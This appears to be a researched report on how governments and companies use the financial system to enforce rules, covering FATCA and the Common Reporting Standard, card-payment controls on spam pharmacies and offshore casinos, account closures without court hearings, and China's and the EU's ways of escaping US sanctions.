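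Much of the money in foreign accounts belongs to the very rich, though most account holders are not rich. More than 60 percent of people in the top 0.01 percent of incomes had a foreign account, and this group owned about 30 percent of the assets that Johannesen and colleagues could trace to individuals. The top 0.1 percent made up 3 percent of owners but held 46 percent of the wealth. The typical account was fairly small, belonged directly to one person and was outside the tax havens. Many of these owners were probably immigrants to the United States or Americans living abroad.

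Partnerships owned 1.4 percent of the accounts but 32 percent of the money, and most were in finance. To find the people behind them, Johannesen and colleagues used the forms that partnerships send to their partners, and repeated the process when a partner was itself a partnership. A Cayman account held through a partnership does not necessarily involve tax evasion, since many hedge funds with American investors lawfully operate from there.

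The study does not estimate how much tax FATCA has raised, but it sets out how to calculate the effect on people who kept accounts in tax havens:

$$\text{Extra tax} = W \times r \times t \times (c_1 - c_0)$$

Here *W* is the wealth in havens, about $1.9 trillion, and *r* is its yearly return, which Johannesen and colleagues put at 5 to 7 percent. The tax rate is *t*, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the shares of income that owners declare without and with FATCA. Three combinations give very different answers:

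| Tax rate | Rise in share of income declared | Extra tax per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 percentage points | $0.7–1 billion |
| 25% | 35 percentage points | $8–12 billion |
| 25% | 90 percentage points | $21–30 billion |

Johannesen and colleagues do not say which estimate is closest to the truth, because nobody knows how much of this income its owners declared before. Congress's tax staff had projected that FATCA would raise $8 billion in total from 2010 to 2020. The IRS had spent almost $683 million on FATCA by 2024, which even the lowest estimate would cover in about a year. This comparison excludes foreign banks' costs and assumes that the reports make people more honest.

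### Reports that the IRS could not match or did not use

The IRS needs a taxpayer number to match a bank's report to a tax return. In 2018, accounts reported without one held about a quarter of the reported wealth. *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019), by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that missing and inaccurate numbers made matching difficult and that the IRS lacked consistent and complete data on foreign assets.

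Johannesen and colleagues could not link 62 percent of the wealth reported outside tax havens to an owner's tax return, compared with 12 percent of the wealth reported in havens. They suggest that havens may report more carefully because they are under more scrutiny.

Even when the IRS could identify people, it rarely pursued them. TIGTA examined an IRS campaign against Americans with large foreign accounts who had not declared them on the form FATCA requires. The campaign covered tax years 2019 to 2021 and started with 1,609 names. Staff removed 447 because of faulty data and 757 who had declared their accounts on a different form, leaving 405.

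The campaign referred 164 of the 405 people for possible examination. The IRS examined 12 and charged five of them $39.7 million in additional tax and $80,000 in penalties. Most of the other cases ended without change. The remaining 241 people received letters, most of which did not require an answer. Thirty-four of them then corrected their returns and reported about $1.4 million in extra tax.

The 405 people supposedly had nearly $6.2 trillion abroad, but three of them accounted for almost $6 trillion of that. Those three balances are very probably errors, because they exceed the total that Johannesen and colleagues found for all Americans. TIGTA left the three out when it calculated that the people referred for examination had an average of $1.3 billion in unreported accounts. Some of the other balances may be wrong too, which could explain why so many examinations found nothing.

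TIGTA wanted the IRS to impose the initial $10,000 penalty for failing to file on everyone it had not examined. The IRS refused, saying it had to consider the facts of each case. The penalty would probably have made little difference to the richest people. Even the maximum of $60,000 is less than 0.01 percent of $1.3 billion, so they have more to fear from an examination that finds unpaid tax.

IRS officials say that FATCA data supports many kinds of enforcement and that results from one campaign therefore understate its value. They gave TIGTA no figures to support this, and they rejected its recommendation to measure the programme's effect on compliance. The IRS is also less able to use the reports because the division mainly responsible for FATCA lost 742 revenue agents in the 2025 fiscal year.

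### Houses, art and shell companies

Banks report financial accounts, so a person can avoid being reported by holding other assets instead. De Simone and colleagues found that investment in homes and artwork grew after FATCA. If an American sells the shares in a foreign account to buy a flat in London, the bank has nothing to report the following year, although any rent is still taxable in the United States.

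Americans can also avoid being reported by holding an account through a shell company. The Daily Upside's *Ultra-Rich Americans Seek Refuge in Offshore Accounts* describes this loophole, which the US Senate Finance Committee identified. The shell company registers with the IRS as a financial institution, which makes it responsible for reporting its own American owners. The bank sees a valid registration number and reports nothing, and the shell company doesn't report its owner either.

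The IRS campaign skipped the group in which non-filers were probably most numerous. In 2019 the IRS found almost 4,700 possible non-filers with large balances, but dropped 87 percent of them without review because they belonged to a category whose name TIGTA blacked out. According to TIGTA, this category made up 3 percent of the accounts that banks reported in 2018 and held 46 percent of the wealth. Partnerships, companies and other entities have almost exactly these shares in Johannesen and colleagues' data, so the category was very probably entities.

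### The cost to Americans abroad

FATCA burdens many people who have nothing to hide. A teacher from Ohio who moves to France needs a local account for her salary and rent, and her French bank must report it even if she owes no American tax. People born in the United States who left as babies face the same problem, because they are usually still citizens. Some have no taxpayer number and don't learn they need one until their bank asks for it.

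Some foreign banks closed Americans' accounts or refused to open new ones. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against financial secrecy, acknowledges this in its *Fact Sheet Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)* but argues that the law no longer keeps Americans from getting banking services. Even if every country has a bank that will accept Americans, they may have fewer choices and pay more. There is little systematic evidence on how many people have lost accounts.

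De Simone and colleagues also found that more Americans gave up their citizenship after FATCA. McDevitt-Pugh and Lammers (2026), writing to Congress for Democrats Abroad, say the US State Department accepts that the law is part of the reason. Others may have renounced because of the underlying tax, which FATCA made harder to ignore.

To reduce the burden, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), which represents taxpayers within the IRS, suggested that Americans' FATCA forms should not have to include accounts in the country where they live. This would save the teacher some paperwork, but her bank would still have to report her. The IRS has also given banks in Model 1 countries more time to obtain missing taxpayer numbers, with relief that runs through 2027. This makes them less likely to close accounts but leaves the IRS with records it cannot match.

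A bill introduced in December 2024 would have gone further by reducing both the tax and the filing duties of qualifying Americans abroad, as The Tax Adviser's *A proposal to end citizenship-based taxation for US citizens living overseas* explains. They could have chosen to pay US tax only on income from the United States. The bill expired with that Congress, and nobody had reintroduced it as of mid-2026, according to Greenback Tax Services' *Residence-Based Taxation for Americans Abroad* (2026).

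### What the United States gives in return

Foreign governments complain that the United States demands more information than it provides. Under the reciprocal version of Model 1, the IRS tells a partner government about interest and certain other American income that the partner's residents receive. It does not send their account balances and generally does not identify foreigners who hold an account through a company. If a Mexican businessman puts his savings in a Florida bank through a Delaware company, Mexico's tax authority may learn nothing. A Mexican bank, however, must look for any American owners of a company that opens an account.

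In these agreements the United States promised to seek equal exchange, but Congress has not passed the legislation this would require. The country has since moved further from that goal. Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, reported in August that FinCEN had permanently exempted American businesses from disclosing their true owners to the government. American banks must still check their customers, but the government does not collect these businesses' ownership records, so the IRS cannot share them.

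Foreign governments have few ways to press the United States for more. Their banks need American income, while American banks depend much less on income from any one of these countries. A government that withdrew from its agreement in protest would mostly hurt its own banks.

### The Common Reporting Standard

Other governments adopted FATCA's method without its penalty. In 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). More than 100 countries have adopted it, though the United States has not. Under the CRS, a bank in Singapore identifies customers who are tax residents of Germany and reports them to Singapore's tax authority, which sends the information to Germany. Because the CRS is based on residence instead of citizenship, the French bank would not report the Ohio teacher as a foreign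 taxpayer.

Banks comply with the CRS because their own governments have made it law and can punish them for ignoring it. No country withholds income from a bank that does not comply. Governments such as Germany's join because they want information about their own taxpayers. The Cayman Islands have no income tax and little use for such information. Tax havens like these had other reasons to join, including public reviews of their performance and the risk that the European Union would blacklist them. All five havens without a FATCA agreement in Johannesen and colleagues' study, including Monaco and Belize, take part in the CRS.

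The CRS therefore shows that a large reporting system can operate without a threat to banks' income, but it does not show that one could have started without such a threat. FATCA had already made banks build systems for identifying foreign customers and had led many governments to relax bank secrecy. Extending those systems to more countries cost less than building new ones would have.

The evidence on the two schemes is similar. Johannesen and colleagues cite several studies that found declines in offshore deposits, and others that found more money going into property and art. The CRS also has a large geographical gap. A German can avoid it by moving money to an American bank, and the IRS will tell Germany less about the account than a Singaporean bank would have to report.

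### Crypto-assets

Neither scheme fully covered crypto-assets such as bitcoin, which people can hold without a bank. The OECD has added a parallel scheme, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. Exchanges, brokers and similar businesses must find out where their customers are resident for tax purposes. Each year they report to their own tax authority how much each customer bought, sold and transferred, and the authority sends this to the customer's country of residence. Businesses in the European Union, Britain and other early participants began collecting the information in January 2026, and governments are due to start sharing it in 2027. In 2025, a White House report recommended that the United States join.

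Like the CRS, the framework relies on each country's own penalties. It covers a business if the business is incorporated or managed in a participating country or has an office there, among other grounds. An exchange can move more easily than a traditional bank, so the framework depends on the countries that attract exchanges taking part too.

Reporting also depends on people using exchanges. No business has anything to report about someone who keeps crypto-assets in a wallet that no company controls and trades directly with other people. If that person first buys the assets on an exchange, the exchange must report the total value of any transfers to such wallets, but the tax authority will not see what happens to the assets afterwards.

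## Card payments as a control on spam sellers and offshore gambling sites

The owner of a website can move it to another country in minutes for a few dollars, much as the operator of an AI agent can move its hosting. This makes offshore casinos and sellers of counterfeit goods hard to shut down directly. But most of their Western customers pay by card, and a business can take cards only if a bank agrees to serve it. Brand owners and the US government have both used this dependence on banks against businesses they could not otherwise reach.

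A card payment passes through two banks. The issuing bank gave the customer the card, and the acquiring bank provides the merchant account through which the seller receives the money. Visa or Mastercard runs the network between them. When a customer places an order, the acquiring bank asks the issuing bank to authorise the payment. The request identifies the acquiring bank and its country and carries a four-digit code for the seller's type of business, such as 5912 for a pharmacy. The issuing bank can refuse the payment based on any of these details.

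### Tracing spam to three banks

By 2010 the people who sent spam rarely sold anything themselves. They advertised for affiliate programmes, which ran the online shops, took the payments, arranged delivery and paid the spammers a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), set out to find every business that such a sale depended on. They worked in four steps:

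1. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010.
2. Their software visited the sites and recorded who had registered each domain name and who hosted the pages.
3. They grouped pages with similar code, which let them link about 69,000 domains to 45 affiliate programmes selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software.
4. They tried to buy something from each major programme, using a new prepaid Visa card for each order. The company that issued the cards then told them which bank had asked for the money.

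One order shows how widely a seller could spread its operations. It began with an email advertising Viagra, sent from a network of hijacked computers. The email's link led to a domain registered in Russia, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page ran from an address in Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

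Levchenko and colleagues attempted 120 purchases, and the 76 that were authorised went through only 13 banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, served the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam. The 95 percent is a share of advertising, not of sales, which nobody outside the programmes could observe. The estimate also relies on the assumption that all of a programme's sites used the same bank, which the test purchases contradicted only twice.

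### Why a bank was harder to replace than a domain

Other parts of the business were concentrated too, but sellers could replace them easily.

| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 when bought in bulk, from any of about 900 registrars |
| Web hosting | Over 80% of spam led to sites at just 100 internet addresses | From $30 a month, or $5 to $200 for a thousand hijacked computers |
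| Merchant account | Three banks served over 95% of the spam | Days or weeks of checks, set-up fees and money held back by the bank |

The sellers could replace internet addresses more easily than banks. An enforcer who looked only at market shares might have gone after the 100 internet addresses, but the sellers would have rented others the same day. Thousands of banks could in principle have replaced the three in the study, but few would knowingly take such customers. Levchenko and colleagues could not find even a middleman who would open an account in less than five days.

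They kept ordering for another four months. Many programmes stayed with the same bank, and most of those that moved chose another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared, also in Azerbaijan. However, nobody was yet trying hard to close the accounts, so these orders did not test how sellers would respond to pressure.

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressure on the acquiring banks would work quickly enough, partly because the sales might be legal in those banks' countries. They proposed instead that American issuing banks refuse certain payments to the acquiring banks. A few test purchases could keep a list of those banks up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts.

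### When brand owners complained

Brand owners and the card networks put pressure on the acquiring banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how a company that found a site selling counterfeits of its products would buy one and report the purchase to Visa or Mastercard. The network then identified the acquiring bank and told it to deal with the seller or face fines. A bank that still did not act could lose the right to provide merchant accounts. Visa could therefore discipline a bank in Baku under the bank's membership contract, whether or not Azerbaijan's law forbade the sale.

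McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for about two years, placed 429 successful orders and obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers checked what happened at the next purchase and compared this with accounts that went out of use without a recorded complaint. The percentages below come from their counts.

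| After an account went out of use | Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller used the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Seller used another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later purchase worked | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints mostly led pharmacies to switch banks, and few stopped selling. The software sellers were more likely to disappear, though the last column covers only 16 accounts. Brand owners also chose whom to complain about, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

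The study does not measure how long sellers went without card payments, but McCoy and colleagues say that finding a suitable new bank could take weeks. One pharmacy programme, PharmCash, lost two accounts after complaints in November 2011, opened two more at the same banks, lost those and moved to two Chinese banks. Each move could be expensive even if sales soon resumed, because banks commonly held back 10 percent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A seller that lost its account probably lost this money, which in many cases exceeded $1 million.

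Counterfeit software almost disappeared from the card networks. One large software maker complained about every programme selling it, and then about each new account those programmes opened. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. A forum user soon reported that all the counterfeit software programmes had shut. A Latvian bank that served some of these sellers collapsed at about the same time, but it had handled only 7 of the study's 130 successful software purchases, so the complaints were probably the main cause.

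Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products. They went on selling counterfeits of other brands, whose owners had not complained, and the company's campaign gave no one else standing to object.

### How the pharmacies adapted

The pharmacies had more money at stake and faced less systematic complaints. Even so, one of their advertisers wrote in March 2012 that "Visa is burning us with napalm". Some programmes tried to keep out test buyers by telephoning new customers or asking them for identity documents, and one asked for a prescription. These checks also put off real customers. An advertiser for a programme that demanded photo identification said only about 10 percent of orders were going through.

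Pharmacies also disguised their payments. In 2010, about 90 percent used the correct business code. After Visa tightened its rules in 2011, about half used a false one, such as the code for a grocery shop, and by mid-2012 closer to 70 percent did. The false codes made pharmacies harder to spot but gave the acquiring bank a clear reason to close the account, because false coding breaks the network's rules whatever the product.

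Programmes had little success replacing cards with Western Union, electronic cheques, cash on delivery, PayPal or bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier research in which one large online pharmacy received over 95 percent of its revenue through card networks and similar systems. They also found that the software sellers' experiments with PayPal and bitcoin had failed. Spammers' customers were usually buying on impulse from a stranger and would not learn a new way to pay.

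Specialist firms gave sellers more lasting help. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes firms that obtain card processing for sellers of counterfeit goods and had become essential to those sellers' profits. According to APWG's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*, an account of later research by McCoy and others, these firms set up shell companies, open merchant accounts in the companies' names and try to detect test buyers. A seller no longer has to persuade a bank to accept it, and can return to business once the firm connects it to another account. McCoy still thought in 2018 that closing accounts was worthwhile, since a shell company and its bank account cost far more to replace than a website. But the brand owner has to keep paying for test purchases as long as the seller stays in business.

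### Card codes and offshore casinos

American banks were refusing card payments to online casinos years before Congress required it. In the late 1990s Visa and Mastercard began requiring these casinos to send two codes with each payment, one for gambling and one for online sales. Banks that issued cards could then program their computers to refuse any payment with both codes. GAO's *Internet Gambling* (2002) found that eight large issuers, which accounted for more than 80 percent of US purchases on Visa and Mastercard cards, were all doing this by June 2002.

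Banks had their own reason to block online gambling charges, because gamblers who lost money sometimes refused to pay their card bills, arguing that the debt was illegal. Citibank, which had about 12 percent of the US credit card market, did not agree to block the charges until 2002, when an investigation by New York's attorney general led to a settlement, according to Mondaq's *Citibank Promises to Block Online Gambling Credit Card Charges*.

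Some casino operators told researchers that banks were rejecting four out of five card requests. Analysts at Bear Stearns said they might cut their forecast of the industry's 2003 revenue from $5 billion to $4.2 billion. That cut would be 16 percent, far less than the 80 percent rejection rate, which suggests that many gamblers found another way to pay. GAO found that two thirds of the 162 gambling sites it surveyed in the summer of 2002 advertised PayPal. Payments through such services often reached the issuing bank without the gambling code. PayPal's new owner, eBay, had by then announced that it would end PayPal's gambling business.

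The codes could not distinguish lawful bets from unlawful ones. A bank that blocked the codes would also refuse payments from an American visiting a country where online gambling was legal. When New Jersey licensed online casinos in 2013, many banks still declined their customers' cards.

### The 2006 Act

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which became law on 13 October 2006, made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept most kinds of payment for unlawful online bets. It also required American payment firms to have procedures for stopping such payments. The Act relied on other federal and state laws to determine which bets were unlawful.

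The Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-exclusive examples of policies and procedures* describes what would satisfy the rule. Before opening an account for a business, a bank should assess the risk that it runs online gambling. If the risk is more than minimal, the business must either certify that it does not run online gambling or produce a licence or a reasoned legal opinion, along with an outside check on how it verifies customers' age and location. Card systems can rely on payment codes instead, if the network tests whether merchants use them honestly and looks for suspicious payment volumes. Firms also need a procedure for closing accounts.

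These duties fall mostly on the gambling business's bank, which knows more about the business than the gambler's bank does. But an offshore casino's bank is usually offshore too. The examples for wire transfers cover only the recipient's bank, so a gambler's bank in Ohio that wires money to a casino's account in Costa Rica has no comparable check to make.

### Who left and who stayed

PartyGaming, the owner of PartyPoker, announced on the first working day after Congress passed the bill that it was leaving the United States, without waiting for the banks to act. It earned 75 percent of its revenue from Americans, according to InterGame's *Consolation in consolidation*. The other publicly traded operators followed. Their combined stock market value fell by $8 billion in a day, according to Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S*.

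American visits to ten popular gambling sites fell 56 percent that October, according to Nielsen figures in MediaPost's *President Signs Bill; Internet Gambling Folds in Half*. PartyPoker's visitors fell 67 percent, and it lost more visitors than the other nine sites combined. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, both privately owned, had stayed in the American market. PokerStars lost 18 percent of its visitors, while Full Tilt Poker gained 42 percent.

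Payment blocking under the Act cannot explain this fall, because most banks did not have to comply with the rules until June 2010, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Introduction* to the rules. The listed companies left because they had public shareholders and known executives, and a clear criminal law threatened them directly. Private operators had less to lose by staying, and more to gain once their largest competitor had gone. PokerStars soon became the world's largest poker site.

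Offshore poker companies that kept serving American players needed banks that would handle the payments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011) sets out what prosecutors alleged against PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker. At first, the companies' payment processors invented hundreds of online shops that supposedly sold goods such as jewellery and golf balls, and American banks handled the deposits as ordinary purchases. By late 2009 the banks had found and closed many of these accounts, so the companies and their processors turned to small banks in financial trouble. One processor and an associate allegedly agreed to invest $10 million in SunFirst Bank in Utah in exchange for a stake of more than 30 percent and the bank's agreement to process poker payments.

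A failing bank is hard to deter even if it depends entirely on American business. SunFirst needed money to survive, so the poker payments were worth more to it than they would have been to a healthy bank, and threats to its future mattered less.

In April 2011 prosecutors charged eleven people, obtained an order freezing about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, and seized five domain names. PokerStars and Full Tilt got their domains back under agreements that let them repay American players and serve foreigners but barred deposits from the United States. Prosecutors announced in February 2012 that Ryan Lang, one of the processors, had pleaded guilty. Payment controls had raised the companies' costs for more than four years and left evidence of fraud, but only criminal charges and seizures got the companies out of the American market.

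### Offshore gambling today

Offshore gambling sites still serve Americans. Many now take bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, often offering a larger bonus than for card deposits, and many also accept cards. Regular gamblers have more reason than a spammer's customers to learn an unfamiliar payment method, because they will use it again and may want to withdraw winnings the same way.

Nobody knows how large this market is. The American Gaming Association, which represents legal casinos, estimated in 2025 that illegal and unregulated operators earned $53.9 billion a year, or 31.9 percent of the whole US market, including revenue from gambling machines in physical premises (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Casino lobby says illegal operators control one-third of U.S. gambling activity*). An estimate commissioned by a campaign group put unregulated online gambling alone at $97.4 billion, against $28.3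 billion for legal sites (GamblingHarm.org, *US Offshore Gambling Growth Outpacing Legal Sites, Report Says*). GamblingHarm.org's *Completely Made Up Numbers* points out that offshore operators share no data and that the industry uses such estimates to lobby for more legal betting.

The trend in sports betting is a little more informative, because the estimates come from one organisation. According to Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows*, the casino association estimated that the illegal share of revenue fell from 36 percent in 2022 to 24 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the amount bet illegally rose by about $20 billion. Legal competitors seem to have taken much of the growth, but neither they nor the payment rules shrank the illegal market.

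### Punishment without a hearing

Payment firms can close a merchant account within a month because they don't need a court's approval. Critics object that this lets private companies punish people whom no court has found guilty. A counterfeit seller caught by a test purchase draws little sympathy, but payment firms have also used this power against lawful customers.

In December 2010, days after WikiLeaks began publishing confidential US diplomatic cables, PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and Bank of America stopped handling donations to it. American politicians had condemned WikiLeaks, but no court had convicted it, and the US Treasury said the following month that it lacked evidence to put the group on its sanctions list. WikiLeaks said the cut-off cost it 95 percent of its revenue. Its payment processor sued Visa's Icelandic partner for breach of contract and won, but Iceland's Supreme Court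 did not decide the case until April 2013.

Operation Choke Point began in 2013, when the US Justice Department subpoenaed more than 50 banks and payment processors to find those that helped fraudulent merchants. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had already published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk, which included lawful trades such as firearms sales and payday lending alongside frauds. Payday lenders complained that banks were closing their accounts under official pressure. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department said in 2017 that the operation was over. An internal review had found that the department's lawyers did not set out to close lawful businesses, but fear of an investigation can lead banks to drop lawful customers without being told to.

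In July 2025, two online shops restricted adult video games without a government order. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, then banned content that broke its payment processors' rules and removed many titles. A smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult content from search, including work that nobody had complained about, while it reviewed what it could keep. Mastercard said it had not required any restrictions on games and allowed all lawful purchases. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage its brand. Game makers had no obvious way to appeal, since each company could say that another had made the decision.

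Payment firms can reasonably argue that they need some freedom to refuse business, because they bear losses when a merchant defrauds its customers and can be punished for helping it. A court case may also come far too late against a seller who can replace a website in minutes. But a government can bring cases against payment firms instead of relying on their fear of punishment. Smith (2018), in *The Federal Trade Commission's Enforcement of Operation Chokepoint-Related Businesses*, told Congress about the agency's actions against payment processors that facilitate fraud. In a contested case of this kind, the agency has to prove its claims, which gives lawful merchants some protection from being refused service on a bank's guess.

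The defence is strongest where the evidence is specific and the seller's conduct is illegal, as when a test purchase turns up a counterfeit. It is much weaker for WikiLeaks and the games, where payment firms were enforcing their own standards or responding to public pressure. Prior notice and an appeal would also carry less risk in such cases, because a well-known publisher or shop is unlikely to disappear during the review.

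President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025 on fair access to banking sought to discourage such refusals. It told regulators to stop treating harm to a bank's reputation as a reason to press it to drop customers. It also told them to look for banks that had refused people over their politics, religion or lawful business, and to penalise those banks where the law allowed.

Such penalties give a bank a reason to keep riskier accounts. In the earlier example, a bank did best to drop a small importer once keeping the account carried more than a 1 in 25,000 chance of a cut-off. If closing the account also carried a 1 percent chance of a $5 million penalty, the bank would keep the importer until the chance of a cut-off reached about 1 in 7,000. This would protect the importer, but also any front company that looked just like it. The order's instructions are mainly for bank regulators, so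 they do not directly change the card networks' own rules, which were at the centre of the dispute over games.

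## How targets and other governments escape financial pressure

A government has more ways to escape financial pressure than a spam seller, which can only look for another bank when it loses one. A government can move payments to a system the enforcer does not control, forbid its companies to obey the enforcer, or withhold something the enforcer needs. China is now doing all three, partly to protect its purchases of Iranian oil.

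### Yuan payments and CIPS

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) does for the yuan roughly what CHIPS does for the dollar. When a Chinese company pays a foreign supplier through CIPS, the yuan move between participating banks, and nobody needs an account in New York. American authorities therefore cannot block the payment or see it in an American bank's records, but they can still threaten the banks at either end with secondary sanctions.

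| System | Currency | Average value per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Fedwire | Dollar | Over $4,700 billion (2025) |
| CHIPS | Dollar | $2,210 billion (early 2026) |
| CIPS | Yuan | $99 billion (May 2026) |
| mBridge | Mostly digital yuan | About $0.2 billion (June 2024 to December 2025) |

CIPS therefore handles about a twentieth as much as CHIPS. Its growth has been uneven. Its total for 2025 was 180.2 trillion yuan, only 3 percent more than in 2024, according to China Daily. The daily average jumped to a record $133.5 billion in March 2026, after the United States attacked Iran, but by May it had fallen to 5 percent above its level a year earlier. FXC Intelligence (2026), which reports these monthly figures, also notes that CIPS still relies on SWIFT to carry many of its messages. A bank that loses access to SWIFT could therefore have trouble using CIPS too.

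Much of the yuan's cross-border use has little to do with buying goods. Shanghai's cross-border yuan business grew 26 percent to 20.38 trillion yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's cross-border RMB business tops 20 trillion yuan in H1* (2026). Trade, other current payments and direct investment made up only 2.3 trillion of that.

CIPS handles far less money than the dollar systems, but already far more than a country like Iran needs. China's independent refineries imported 1.49 million barrels of Iranian crude a day in the first quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $80 a barrel, that is about $120 million a day, or roughly a tenth of one percent of what CIPS handles daily. Iran's difficulty is finding banks that will make the payments. Nearly 1,800 institutions use CIPS directly or through another member, but many also have dollar business, and joining CIPS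 does not make them more willing to risk losing it.

Yuan are also less useful to a seller than dollars, because China restricts the movement of money across its border. A foreigner can easily spend yuan on Chinese goods but has fewer ways to invest or exchange them. The problem is worse with currencies that have fewer uses. Russia's foreign minister said in May 2023 that Russia had billions of rupees from oil sales in Indian banks and could not use them.

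### Banks with no dollars to lose

A refinery source told S&P Global (2026) that payments for Iranian oil usually go through small local Chinese banks that are isolated from the dollar system and settle in yuan. Such a bank has almost no access to the US financial system, so even the certainty of losing it would not deter the bank. For years, China also used Bank of Kunlun to keep Iranian business away from its large banks.

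These banks charge high fees. Iranian suppliers often offer a discount for payment in cryptocurrency, but the same source said the discount only offsets the cost of hiring an agent abroad, which is necessary because China bans crypto. American pressure therefore acts like a tax on this trade, though it does not seem to have reduced the trade much before the American naval blockade. The United States sanctioned four Chinese refineries over Iranian oil during 2025, and the independent refineries' imports in the first quarter of 2026 were still 3 percent higher than a year earlier.

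Refineries that expect sanctions are also registering new companies and opening separate bank accounts. The enforcer then has to find each new company before it can threaten that company's bank, much as brand owners had to find each new merchant account a pharmacy opened.

### Digital currencies, barter and gold

The mBridge platform lets banks in several countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, pay one another directly in digital currencies issued by their central banks. Payments move on a shared ledger, so they don't need a correspondent bank or SWIFT. *China's mBridge CBDC Platform Settled $69bn in 18 Months, PBOC Official Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that 49 commercial banks have joined, 21 of them foreign.

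By the end of 2025, mBridge had settled $69 billion, about a thirtieth of what CHIPS processed on an average day that year. About 95 percent of that was in digital yuan, so for now mBridge is mainly another way to pay in yuan. In June 2026 China signed up 26 financial institutions for cross-border digital-yuan payments, but even the digital yuan's large domestic volume is tiny beside conventional international payments, according to The Next Web's *China signs up 26 financial institutions for digital-yuan cross-border payments*.

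Barter avoids banks, but each side must want what the other has. Sri Lanka agreed in 2021 to pay a $251 million debt for Iranian oil with tea worth $5 million a month, which would take just over four years. China can barter on a much larger scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies were building infrastructure in Iran in exchange for oil, under an arrangement worth up to $8.4 billion in 2024. This gives Iran roads and power plants, but no money to spend elsewhere.

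France, Germany and Britain tried a more flexible form of barter in 2019 through a company called INSTEX. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter to Iran, and under a matching arrangement in Iran, the Iranian importer would pay the Iranian exporter, so no money would cross the border. But European companies had stopped buying Iranian oil, so there were few imports to match with exports. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

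Gold is accepted almost everywhere, and no foreign bank can freeze it while its owner keeps it at home, but paying with it means physically moving it. In 2020 Venezuela reportedly flew about nine tonnes of gold, worth about $500 million, to Tehran to pay for help with its refineries. This can work for an occasional large debt between governments, but it would be very awkward for thousands of ordinary shipments.

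### The European blocking statute

A government can also make it illegal to obey the enforcing government. The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996, in response to American sanctions that reached European companies trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to comply with listed American laws and lets anyone harmed by compliance claim damages. A company can ask the European Commission for an exemption if disobeying the American law would seriously damage its interests.

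In August 2018 the EU extended its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, to the Iran sanctions that President Trump was restoring after leaving the nuclear agreement. European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total had agreed to develop part of a huge Iranian gas field and had spent less than €40 million on the project. It said that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of the company's financing and that Americans held over 30 percent of its shares. No European fine could plausibly have matched the loss of those banks. A company could also say it had left for commercial reasons, and member states, which set the penalties, rarely tried to prove otherwise.

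The EU's Court of Justice made this excuse harder to use in December 2021. Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary had cut off the telephone and internet service of Bank Melli's branch in Hamburg, a customer worth about €2,000 a month, soon after the United States put the Iranian bank back on its sanctions list. The parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The court held that:

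- The statute applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to act.
- A company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was complying with the sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason.
- A national court can cancel the termination unless this would be disproportionate. It must weigh the losses the company would face and consider whether it asked for an exemption.

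The last point limits the statute where American pressure is strongest, because a company with more to lose in the United States has a better argument that making it keep the customer would be disproportionate.

### China's order of 2 May 2026

China's Ministry of Commerce adopted similar rules in January 2021 and first used them on 2 May 2026, when it forbade compliance with American sanctions on five refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. The largest, Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, can process 20 million tonnes of crude a year, more than a third of the five refineries' combined capacity. Hengli denies trading with Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *This sprawling Chinese refinery is bankrolling Tehran* (2026).

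| | EU blocking statute | China's May order |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Listed American laws on Cuba and Iran | American sanctions on five named refineries |
| Binds | EU residents and companies incorporated in the EU | Chinese people and companies, Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreigners in China |
| Exemptions | From the European Commission | From the Ministry of Commerce |
| Penalties | Set by each member state | Warnings, orders to correct the conduct, and fines of no stated size |
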